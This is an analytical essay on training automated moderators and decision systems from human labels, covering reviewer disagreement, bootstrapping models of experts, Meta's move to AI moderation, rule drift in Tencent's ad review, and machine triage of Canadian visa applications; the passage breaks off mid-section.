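The learned ranking matches the average benefit in some cases, such as when people's benefits vary around the average in the same random way for every answer. Momentary carelessness may cause roughly this kind of variation, but Pell Grants don't, since they matter enormously to a minority and hardly at all to everyone else. Average benefit isn't always a good goal either, because pursuing it can mean catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

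### Reward models that keep several views

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides the proposed solutions into two kinds. One kind uses information about the labelers to learn a separate reward for each person or group, and the other gives each answer a range of possible rewards.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns personal reward models with a method such as LoRe (2025), which fits a small number of shared reward functions and a set of weights for each labeler. One person's reward might be 90% the first function and 10% the second, while another person's is an even mix. Sharing the functions helps because a single labeler may not have compared enough answers to train a separate reward model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* then draws a jury from these personal reward models.

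In the example with A and B, personal rewards would show that 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. If a chatbot had data on which group each user belonged to, it could give each person the better answer for them. The rewards still wouldn't show that the group preferring B gains ten times as much, because its members would choose B whether they gained a little or a lot. If the chatbot had to give everyone the same answer, the original problem would return.

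Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal belongs to the other family. In one version, each answer gets an average reward μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a labeler prefers A is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B))/√(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A large spread warns developers that people may be divided about an answer, though not who is on which side. Comparisons alone may not determine the numbers, however. A gap of 1 with a combined spread of 4 predicts that 60% of labelers will prefer A, and so does a gap of 2 with a spread of 8. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* deals with this kind of ambiguity by adding coarse labels for the quality of individual answers.

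*Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that such methods can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target at the end. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently, before deciding what a system should do about the disagreement. An archive that stores only the majority's verdict contains none of this information.

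### Telling error from real division

Preserving a minority view has little value if the view is really a mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some preference labels don't express any opinion. A labeler who has to rate a routine greeting may simply pick a number. In two human feedback datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, but the result shows how much a verdict can depend on doubtful labels.

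The most direct way to tell real disagreement from slips is to ask the same person again, as Gordon and colleagues' 2021 method does. When people rated web pages for adult content, removing the estimated slips raised the best possible accuracy only from 79.1% to 79.5%, so nearly all the disagreement looked real. For ratings of article credibility, the best possible accuracy rose from 49.1% to 62.6%. The credibility dataset had no repeated labels, though, so the researchers had to estimate the slips from patterns in the ratings.

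Annotators who answer consistently may still interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each would repeat their own answers a month later, so a developer might conclude that they have different values when they only needed clearer instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that most disagreements in the preference data they studied came from causes such as unclear tasks and different tastes in style. For instance, if a prompt doesn't say how long the answer should be, two careful annotators may well choose differently.

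Reviewers' reasons can help explain their disagreements. The HateXplain workers highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at pairs of workers who had split between "hateful" and "offensive", and in 58% of the pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both. This overlap makes careless reading a less likely explanation, although two people can highlight the same slur while only one realizes that the post is quoting somebody else.

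Disagreements that can be predicted from a person's other labels, as many could in the jury learning study, are also less likely to be random slips. But someone who calls everything toxic to finish faster is very predictable too, so this test works best alongside the others.

### When there has to be one answer

Even when reviewers really are divided, a platform has to decide whether to remove a post. Following the majority leaves the fewest reviewers dissatisfied, and averaging cancels some individual mistakes. It also treats identical posts equally. If reviewers are split 60 to 40 and each post goes to one of them at random, two identical posts get different verdicts 48% of the time. Koshy and colleagues cite research in which users felt singled out when moderators removed their posts and left similar ones up.

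Equal treatment means giving identical posts the same decision, but a model doesn't have to make that decision. Koshy and colleagues' system, Venire, learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to vote and predicts the team's votes on a new comment. It uses the predicted disagreement to choose which comments to recommend for review by a panel.

They tested this in simulations where a second person judged the selected cases and a third broke any tie. On the same toxicity ratings that the jury learning study used, sending just over 30% of cases to panels made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. In a smaller test, where crowdworkers applied one community's real rule against rudeness, about 60% of cases had to go to panels to achieve this.

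Sending the most divisive cases to panels did little to improve consistency in the first test. When opinion is almost evenly split, another vote is nearly as likely to support one side as the other. Consistency improved more when panels got the cases where the first person's decision differed from the predicted majority. But "consistent" here meant matching the majority of all the raters, so this method mostly catches people who depart from the majority view. Picking the divisive cases still uncovered more disagreements than picking at random, which would help a team find where its rules are unclear.

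## When a model of the reviewers beats the reviewers

A clinician may rate the same patient's file differently on two different days, while a formula gives the same rating both times. The best argument for automated reviewers is that, because of this consistency, a model that only imitates people can be more accurate than they are, even if it is never trained on the right answers.

Decades before platforms trained classifiers on moderation verdicts, psychologists found that a model of an expert's judgments can beat the expert. They called this kind of modeling judgmental bootstrapping. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes how a researcher regresses an expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. The regression gives each piece of information a weight, and the weighted sum then replaces the expert.

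### Clinicians and admissions committees

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg could check the ratings because the patients already had a diagnosis, either psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted their ratings from the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses.

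The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical formula's correlation was .31. The gain was small, but the formula beat the psychologist in 26 of the 29 cases. Formulas fitted to a small set of patients were also generally more accurate than the psychologists on new patients.

Goldberg used an equation that shows where the gain comes from:

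r(psychologist) = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

r(formula) = G·Rₑ

Here Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well the psychologist's own formula predicts the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C covers whatever the psychologist gets right that a weighted sum can't express. For the typical psychologist, G was .68 and Rₑ was .46, and their product is the formula's correlation of .31 with the diagnoses. Rₛ was .77, so departing from the formula lowered the psychologist's own correlation by about .07. The last term, with C at .08, added back only about .05.

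Goldberg also averaged all 29 ratings of each patient. The average correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to the average correlated .33. Averaging had already canceled most of the individual raters' slips, so the formula had little left to remove, and the formula lost some of the group's more complicated reasoning. A platform can therefore expect to gain more accuracy by replacing single reviewers with a model than by replacing large panels.

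Robyn Dawes tried the method on graduate admissions in 1971. The psychology department at the University of Oregon had its admissions committee's old ratings of applicants, and faculty ratings of the same people after two to five years in the program. The committee's ratings had a correlation of .19 with the later faculty ratings (Dawes, 1972, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*). A model of the committee, using test scores, college grades and the quality of the college, had a correlation of .25 with them. Both correlations leave out the applicants the committee rejected, whom the faculty never rated, so they don't reflect any skill the committee had at spotting people who would have failed.

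Dawes first thought that the model kept the committee's sound principles and dropped the effects of headaches and boredom. "I was wrong," he wrote a year later. He had reanalyzed five data sets, scaling every variable so that higher meant better and weighting them all equally. Equal weights beat the model of the judges in all five, with a correlation of .48 against .25 for the Oregon ratings. Random weights with the right sign beat the model in three.

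So a model can outdo experts without learning much of their expertise. It may only need to weigh sensible variables the same way every time. Dawes's results don't carry over to moderation so easily, though. His later paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, is about predicting a numerical outcome from numerical information. A post isn't a short list of numbers, each known to raise or lower the outcome. A platform needs labels to find out which features matter at all, so errors in those labels matter more.

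The finding is robust within its domain. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He thought people could apply it blindly where information about outcomes is missing or vague, as is usual in moderation. Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, found that the models also had an average advantage across 249 tasks in 86 articles. Armstrong adds three studies in which bootstrapping improved companies' production decisions.

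### Noise and shared bias

A short calculation gives both the size of the possible gain and its limit. Take a post whose correct severity is t, and suppose a reviewer rates it t + b + e. Here b is a bias that all reviewers share for this kind of post, and e is noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The mean squared error is

E[(b + e)²] = b² + 2b·E[e] + E[e²] = b² + σ².

If b is 0.3 and σ is 0.6, the reviewers' error is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45. A model that learns from many similar posts predicts close to the average rating, t + b, because the noise cancels. If it removed all the noise, its error would be 0.09, a fifth of the reviewers'. It doesn't need several ratings of each post, as long as it can recognize which posts are alike. A real model's error won't get as low as 0.09, since it will sometimes treat different posts as alike.

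More data of the same kind can't reduce the 0.09, and testing against the same reviewers can't reveal it. The model's measured error on a new rating is 0.36, all from noise in the rating. A perfect model that always answered t would have a measured error of 0.45, so a developer comparing the two scores would choose the biased model.

The bias may not show up in an overall average either. If reviewers are 0.3 too harsh on one dialect and 0.3 too lenient on another, their average rating can be right even though both groups of users are treated wrongly.

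### Bail decisions in New York

Recorded outcomes can expose a shared bias. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used court records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict this from the records of defendants judges had released.

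In a simulation, jailing as many people as the judges did, but selecting them by the model's predicted risk, reduced missed court appearances by 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances.

The researchers filled in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, and then tested how much the result depended on this assumption. They also made a comparison that doesn't need the assumption. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Starting with the defendants lenient judges had released, the researchers had the model choose some to jail until its release rate matched a stricter judge's. The model did better than the stricter judges in this comparison too.

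Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model on the judges' own decisions, as in bootstrapping. Following this model would have led to fewer missed appearances than the judges' decisions did. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, perhaps a mood or a defendant's manner in court, seems to have made their decisions worse overall. But a model of the judges repeats the mistakes they share, and a model trained on outcomes can correct some of these.

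Moderation decisions can rarely be checked against a later outcome, the way a bail decision can be checked against whether the defendant missed a court date. A platform can learn that a message was a scam when victims complain, but no later event will show whether a removed post was hateful. The platform can only ask another person, who may share the first reviewer's bias.

### The same mistake on appeal

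Suppose two reviewers each get 20% of cases wrong, independently of each other. If every user with a wrong decision from the first reviewer appeals to the second, 4% of cases stay wrong. If a model with the same error rate decides both the original case and the appeal, using the same information, all 20% can stay wrong.

Real reviewers aren't fully independent, as the four matching verdicts on the Myanmar post show. They find some posts hard for the same reasons. Take 1,000 acceptable posts, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 quote a slur in order to condemn it. Each reviewer wrongly removes 10% of the ordinary posts and 70% of the quotations. A model trained on their verdicts would give the ordinary posts a score of 0.1 and the quotations 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, it would keep all the ordinary posts and remove all the quotations. If every affected user appeals, the results are as follows.

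| First decision | Appeal | Posts wrongly removed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | None | 160 |
| Reviewer | Another reviewer | 58 |
| Model | None | 100 |
| Model | Same model | 100 |
| Model | Reviewer | 70 |

The model makes 37.5% fewer mistakes than a single reviewer, but it raises the error rate for quotations from 70% to 100%. If everyone appeals, two reviewers make fewer mistakes than the model. They still do better when a human hears appeals against the model's decisions, because the remaining errors are all on posts that people also tend to get wrong.

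However, many users never appeal. In this example, even with no working appeal, the model ends up with fewer wrongful removals than the reviewers unless more than about 59% of the affected users challenge a reviewer's decision. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would also help because the model would then leave the quotations up, though it would also leave up any real violations that reviewers recognize less than 80% of the time.

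An automated appeal can be useful if it uses a different model or gets new information. A single software fault can spread very quickly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals very briefly in late 2025. But engineers can fix a bug once for everybody, rather than having to correct a bad habit in thousands of individual reviewers.

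### Meta's move to automated review

Meta is now testing automated moderation on a very large scale. In March 2026, it announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would phase in new AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. They use large language models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta wrote that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%.

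According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the Financial Times reported in June that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta wanted them to handle nine out of ten review tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents this share of tasks as a share of jobs.

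Meta's main evidence is that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. In November, it told the Guardian that these figures came from its latest tests. But they had already appeared in heise online's summary of the June report, and again in July, so either newer tests produced identical results or the figures were already several months old.

It isn't clear how far this is a case of bootstrapping. Meta writes that people train its AI, but does not name the records they use. According to heise online's summary, the language models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* mentions past human decisions in general. Both also report that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. It isn't known whether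 the same training data went into Muse Spark. Appeal decisions would be unusual training data, because they benefit from a second look but cover only cases that somebody disputed. A language model also retains a great deal from its earlier training, so it may lack some of the reviewers' biases and have others of its own.

Meta has only partly disclosed how it defines a "mistake." It says that before using an AI system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that for the company's published measure of wrongful removals, people relabel a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties. Meta hasn't said whether it measured the 13% in either way. If it did, a mistake means a disagreement with other Meta reviewers, and errors those reviewers share with the model don't count. Reviewers'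 judgments can also shift. Meta attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in how it trains reviewers and organizes their work.

By Meta's own measure, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026 (*Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). These figures cover decisions by both people and software. If people were wrong in nine of every hundred removals, 13% fewer mistakes would bring that to just under eight. That is an improvement, but a platform that removed 20% more posts at the new error rate would still wrongly remove more posts than before.

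Meta also said in March that people would keep playing a key role in appeals by users whose accounts it had disabled. That month, Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband on Facebook and Instagram, learned that Meta had flagged her accounts for deletion, citing fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and said she could not request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the New York Times investigation of her case and describes the appeal as automated. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, so these cases are weak evidence of how accurate the new models are. Hanson's case does show that a user can be refused further review when an appeal doesn't correct the first decision.

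In another case, a Juneteenth organization in New York lost its accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. A second reviewer, human or model, who looked only at the posts might have made the same mistake.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the automated systems often remove posts they shouldn't and handle nuance badly, particularly in languages other than English. One said that getting help with a complicated case had become much harder, even for people who know somebody at the company (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The employees also described "skeleton teams" that had lost up to half their staff or more, so some of the problems may come from the cuts rather than the models.

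One outside count is consistent with this. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The numbers depend on which cases the group hears about, and they don't show how many of the takedowns were wrong or automated.

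Meta's average and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. For example, people might get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, while the new systems get 8% wrong in the languages that make up 80% of the work and 11.5% wrong in the rest. The systems' overall error rate would then be 8.7%, which is 13% fewer mistakes than people make, but they would make 15% more mistakes than people in the languages that make up the other 20% of the work.

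Test results for each language would show whether anything like this is happening. In Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs urged Meta to publish similar results, showing how its models perform across different cultures and conflict zones. They also welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages that Meta has served poorly.

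## What happens when the rules change

A label records a verdict under the rules of its day, and it stays in the archive after those rules change. Let P_t(y | x) be the probability that y is the correct verdict on item x at time t. The mix of items changes over time as well, so an archive collected at time t follows

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) · P_t(y | x).

When people start using new emojis to express an old kind of hatred, the distribution of content, P_t(x), changes. Rule drift instead changes P_t(y | x), the probability that a verdict is correct for a given piece of content. Nobody can observe the correct verdict directly, so a platform has to infer rule drift from its reviewers' labels, which can also change because the reviewers have become better or worse at their job.

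Rule drift can start when somebody rewrites the rules, when reviewers come to read the same rules differently, or when people work out their standard only while judging cases. A rewrite is the easiest to notice because it has a date. In March 2026, for example, Meta announced that it would remove QAnon and Antifa content when a post also contains signals of a threat.

Old labels can outweigh new ones for a long time after a rule changes. Suppose a platform has collected labels at a steady rate for five years, and reviewers have always approved posts of a certain kind. The platform then bans these posts, and reviewers start removing all of them. If the platform retrains a classifier on the whole archive, and the classifier can't tell the old posts from the new ones, its score for such a post will be the share of these posts that reviewers removed. That share is t/(t + 5) after t years, or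 about 0.17 after one year, 0.5 after five and 0.8 after twenty. The platform could delete the outdated labels, but first it would have to find them among the labels that are still correct.

### New advertising rules at Tencent

*ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to a model when Tencent, a Chinese internet company, changes its rules for ads. Tencent had added five rules. They cover tutoring ads that exploit parents' anxiety, ads that present physical flaws as barriers to a successful life, investment pitches based on "insider info", false urgency such as fake countdowns, and supplements that claim to cure diseases. The dataset contained 168,000 ads that broke older rules, 32,700 that broke the new ones, and about 480,000 acceptable ads that resembled violations.

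The table gives each model's recall, the share of violating ads it flagged. All the models start from the same base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which can read text and images.

| Training | Recall, old rules | Recall, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.482 | 0.541 |
| Archive only | 0.858 | 0.443 |
| New labels only | 0.432 | 0.748 |
| New labels and 40% of the archive | 0.785 | 0.733 |
| ARGUS | 0.841 | 0.836 |

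Training on the archive made the model much better at applying the old rules and worse at applying the new ones. A likely reason for the decline is that the archive contained ads that break the new rules but were still labeled "compliant", so the model learned to accept them. Ji and colleagues regard these outdated labels as a central difficulty. This explanation is more likely than greater caution, which can also lower recall but should normally raise precision, the share of flagged ads that really break a rule. Precision stayed almost the same, at 0.377 before training and 0.374 after.

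Training only on the new labels caused the opposite problem. Recall on the old rules fell to 0.432, lower than before any training. Machine learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Adding 40% of the archive restored most of the lost ability, but recall on the new rules was slightly lower than with the new labels alone, perhaps because some of the old labels contradicted the new ones.

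The pattern was similar on a public collection of 12,000 Chinese memes. The researchers simulated a rule change by treating one category, memes expressing a dispirited attitude to life, as newly prohibited. A model trained on the other categories found 15% of these memes, while the untrained model found 26%.

A model that reads the rules can work without training on past decisions. GPT-4o, which was not trained on Tencent's labels, found 59% of the ads that broke the new rules, but 55% of the ads it flagged under those rules were acceptable. GPT-4o was two years old by then, so a current model might do much better.

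### Models that argue over old labels

ARGUS is the repair that Ji and colleagues propose. It starts with the mixture of new labels and 40% of the archive, then goes back to the archived ads to correct their labels:

1. The model in training acts as the Prosecutor and writes an argument that an ad breaks a new rule.
2. Another model, the Defender, writes an innocent explanation of the same ad.
3. A model in the role of Umpire looks up the relevant rule and some ads labeled under it, compares the two arguments, and gives a verdict with reasons.
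4. The model in training earns a reward of 1 if its own verdict matches the Umpire's, plus an amount that depends on how similar their reasons are.

A final round covers ads that the model labels compliant but still gives a fairly high probability of being a violation. The model writes down what made the ad suspicious, and the Umpire considers this along with the other two arguments.

Correcting the old labels raised recall on the new rules from 0.733 to 0.792, and the final round raised it to 0.836. Recall on the old rules also rose, ending only slightly below that of the model trained only on the archive. The arguments seem to matter. Without the Prosecutor, recall on the new rules was 0.695. Without the Defender, precision fell from 0.795 to 0.684 because the model flagged more acceptable ads. When the models exchanged verdicts without reasons, both measures fell.

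One example is an ad that promises to teach the core formulas of six years of elementary school math in 15 days, "a Shortcut to Improve Scores!" The Prosecutor called this a false claim that exploits parents' anxiety. The Defender called it rhetoric and argued that the ad didn't explicitly guarantee admission to a school. The Umpire decided against the ad, citing its explicit use of "Shortcut" and "Guaranteed Admission". The headline contains "shortcut", but "guaranteed admission" is a phrase from the rule, and the Defender had denied that the ad promised this. The verdict may well be right, since the rule also prohibits promoting "exam shortcuts", but a careful supervisor would check the ad again before accepting the Umpire's reasons.

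This method replaces human verdicts in the training data with model verdicts. People still write the rules, label some new examples and check a sample of live ads, but nobody has to reread the archive. The final model does well on labeled test ads, which is indirect evidence that the Umpire is usually right, but Ji and colleagues don't report how often people would agree with its corrections. If the Umpire applies a new rule too strictly, it can make the same mistake on every old ad of that kind, much as human reviewers would if they all shared a bias.

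Tencent also tried ARGUS on a small part of its live traffic. The rate at which violations got through, measured by experts who rechecked ads, fell from 1.42% to 0.92%. The rate of wrongful flags fell slightly, from 0.35% to 0.32%. Software handled 76.2% of ads without a person, up from 68.5%, so people reviewed about a quarter fewer ads. This leaves Tencent with fewer recent human verdicts when the next rule arrives.

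### The same rules, read differently

Reviewers may begin to interpret a rule differently even though its text stays the same. This may have happened on Instagram. In Meta's March 2026 report, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity violations rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, an increase of about 54% between the midpoints. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflows. The estimate depends on how reviewers label samples of posts, so users may not have seen more nudity than before.

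If the new training taught reviewers to recognize violations they used to miss, the old figures were too low, and the correct verdicts hadn't changed. If it taught them a stricter reading of the same rules, the change was rule drift. Either way, a classifier trained on labels from both periods would get conflicting examples. Meta could measure the effect by asking newly trained reviewers to relabel a sample from the earlier period.

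In the same report, the reported prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, which Meta attributes to adjustments in its detection technology. Meta therefore presents one change in prevalence as a change on the platform and another as a change in measurement. An outsider who saw only the percentages couldn't tell which was which.

Meta also wrote that it was using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. A single model would apply the rules the same way across a whole sample, but replacing it with a newer version could shift the figures, as retraining people did. If the model that measures violations misapplies a rule in the same way as the model that removes them, both will miss the same posts, and the reported prevalence will be too low.

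### Standards that form during judging

People don't always know their own standard before they apply it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners with experience building software on language models as they graded a model's output. The model usually had to find up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, in each of 100 tweets and describe them in a sentence. Participants graded the results with a thumbs up or down, and a tool called EvalGen turned their criteria into automatic checks and selected the ones that best matched their grades.

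Grading outputs changed participants' criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by rejecting any output in which an entity wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. An output with two proper nouns and one ordinary noun would fail at the start of the session but could pass at the end.

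One participant twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, though they didn't think the output was bad. An archive of such labels would look stable even after the labeler's opinion had changed.

Writing the criterion down doesn't always help, because people can mean different things by the same words. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hashtag symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and matched only the second person's grades. The first person had worked out what the criterion meant only after grading several outputs.

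Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's behavior. A new model with different faults could start the process again. They compare this to how teachers revise a grading scheme as they read more assignments, and how courts develop their standards as new cases arrive.

Nine people working for up to 40 minutes each are thin evidence for such a general claim. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that experts and lay users changed their criteria when they saw outputs, and that language models tended to do so too. But it raises the question of how much of this is real drift and how much is a response to the particular outputs. Someone who has seen ten poor answers may accept the eleventh without changing their mind about what a good answer is. A teacher can regrade the first few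 papers once the scheme is final, but the early labels in a moderation archive stay as they are unless somebody pays for a second review.

### The argument that prediction freezes the law

Written rules don't settle every case, a problem the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the open texture of law. In his best-known example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car but may or may not cover a child's toy car. Even a speed limit can be open to interpretation. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, describes an experiment in which programmers wrote software to issue traffic tickets. In the same scenario, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued almost 500 tickets on average, while those written to follow its intent issued 1.5.

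Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, regards open texture as an advantage. Because people can dispute what "reasonableness" means, courts can apply it to circumstances that no legislator foresaw. Computer code needs an exact meaning in advance. Hildebrandt argues that code therefore freezes the future, since it can't adapt to unforeseen circumstances, and scales the past, since it builds only on earlier decisions. Machine learning doesn't remove the difficulty, because nobody can train an algorithm on future data.

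Her chapter is mainly about law written as computer code. She examines prediction from past judgments separately, in *Data-Driven Prediction of Judgment. Law's New Mode of Existence?* The point about exact meanings applies best to if-then rules such as those of Canada's immigration department. It applies less to a language model, which can work with a word like "reasonable" without a fixed definition. But any model that learns verdicts from an archive carries past decisions forward. Letteron warned in 2018 that "predictive justice" built from precedents could petrify case law and make the law static and rigid.

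If judges decide 1,000 similar cases a year and 5% of their decisions follow a new reading of the law, lawyers can cite those 50 decisions, higher courts can compare them with the other 950, and the new reading may eventually win. A model trained on the same cases, unable to tell them apart, would give the old reading a probability of 0.95. If it decided every case by the more probable verdict, the new reading would disappear from the decisions. The cause is the same consistency that helped models of clinicians outperform the clinicians. In the data, a new idea and a careless mistake can look alike because both depart from the usual pattern.

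Crootof calls the broader danger technological-legal lock-in. Turning rules and procedures into algorithms makes them more permanent, which adds another barrier to legal change. Letting judges override the software may not be enough, because such systems reserve overrides for unusual cases, and unfair results are no longer unusual once social norms have shifted. A judge would have to override the software routinely, and might instead come to accept its way of deciding as natural.

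Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect people's idea of justice to change as well. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from codified justice, which favors standard rules. AI looks efficient and impartial, so it encourages a shift toward codified justice, which in turn encourages more use of AI. One of their examples is the requirement that a murderer acted with a "malignant heart". If software handled the measurable parts of a criminal case well, this moral question could start to seem inefficient, and legislators might replace it with something software can measure more easily.

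Hildebrandt also sees a shift in who interprets the law. Developers choose which features of a case the software considers, and students or paralegals may label those features in thousands of old documents. Their misunderstandings can affect later decisions, although people can still challenge the results in court as long as the system remains subject to the rule of law.

### Stability and the speed of updates

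Human institutions preserve old norms too. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, points out that many of human judges' prejudices are systemic and may come from a shared culture, a similar education or the way judges are selected. Crootof agrees that the common law already has a conservative bent. A model trained on judges' decisions holds the law back only if the judges would have changed before somebody updated the model, and some judges stay in office for decades.

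Stability also has value. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law's durability and generality are old virtues that people may discard in the rush to regulate a new technology. Volokh expects AI judges to make discretionary decisions more consistently, and therefore more predictably, than juries do, which would help people work out what acting "reasonably" requires.

Predictability is a reason to apply rules consistently, but a model could apply a new rule just as consistently from an announced date. A model that still applies a rule after a legislature or platform has replaced it is wrong. Stability is a better reason to keep following past decisions when the text is the same and only some people have begun to read it differently, since the new reading may not last.

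For platforms, the most practical reply is that a company can update a model faster than it can retrain a workforce. Even a model trained on labels may not need a new archive, since ARGUS adapted a trained model using a dataset with about a fifth as many violations of new rules as of old ones. Crootof cites Volokh's proposal to replace AI judges every three years so they keep up with changing legal values, but she expects legal software to lag behind unless somebody requires and funds regular updates.

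Hildebrandt is skeptical even of a system that learns continuously from new data, because somebody has to specify in advance how it will respond, for instance by setting thresholds, and each unforeseen situation makes the instructions more complicated. This objection applies more strongly to a large set of if-then rules than to a language model whose instructions can include a general standard.

A fast update also depends on knowing what to change. Tencent had five new written rules, with labeled examples of each. But nobody announces a gradual change in how people read an old rule, and *Law Prediction and Uncertainty*, a set of slides from Hildebrandt's COHUBICOL research project, notes that such drift can be traced only from past drift. *The Un Modeled World Law and the Limits of Machine Learning* (2025) predicts that software will advance easily in closed areas of law but will need continual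 updating wherever people keep innovating.

Updating an automated reviewer when the rules change requires recent human judgments. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study discovered some of their criteria only by grading outputs themselves. An organization that leaves all the judging to a model could retrain it quickly, but would know less and less about what to train it to do.

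## Sorting legal cases by predicted outcome

A government that doesn't let software decide cases may still use it for triage, which means sorting them by how closely an officer will review each one. A model trained on past decisions identifies the files that officers would almost certainly approve. These go through quickly, while the rest wait for a full review. The model doesn't decide the remaining cases, but the queue a file is placed in can affect what an officer later decides.

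Suppose two visa applicants send in identical files, in which the bank statement doesn't quite match the stated salary. An officer who spends two minutes on the first file may miss the mismatch, while one who spends twenty minutes on the second will probably notice it and may refuse the application. If the second file also carries a high-risk flag, the officer is more likely to take the mismatch for fraud than for a typing error.

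A delay can do as much harm as a refusal. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, studied Reddit posts by people applying for Canadian visas. One applicant was pregnant and wanted her parents with her when the baby came in November, so a visa approved in December would have been little use to her. The posts don't show that triage caused anyone's delay.

### How Canada sorts visitor visa applications

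In 2017, senior managers at IRCC, Canada's immigration department, approved a plan to use models to generate if-then rules for the growing number of visitor visa applications, according to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The department began with online applications from China and India in 2018. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) draws on interviews with public servants to describe this pilot, though 89% of the 198 people contacted declined to take part.

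The sorting has two stages. The first applies "officer rules", which experienced officers wrote. These flag files with signs that the applicant may not qualify, such as a criminal record, and files that need an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child traveling alone. Flagged files go straight to an officer. The rest go to the second stage, which applies "model rules" that software drew from past applications.

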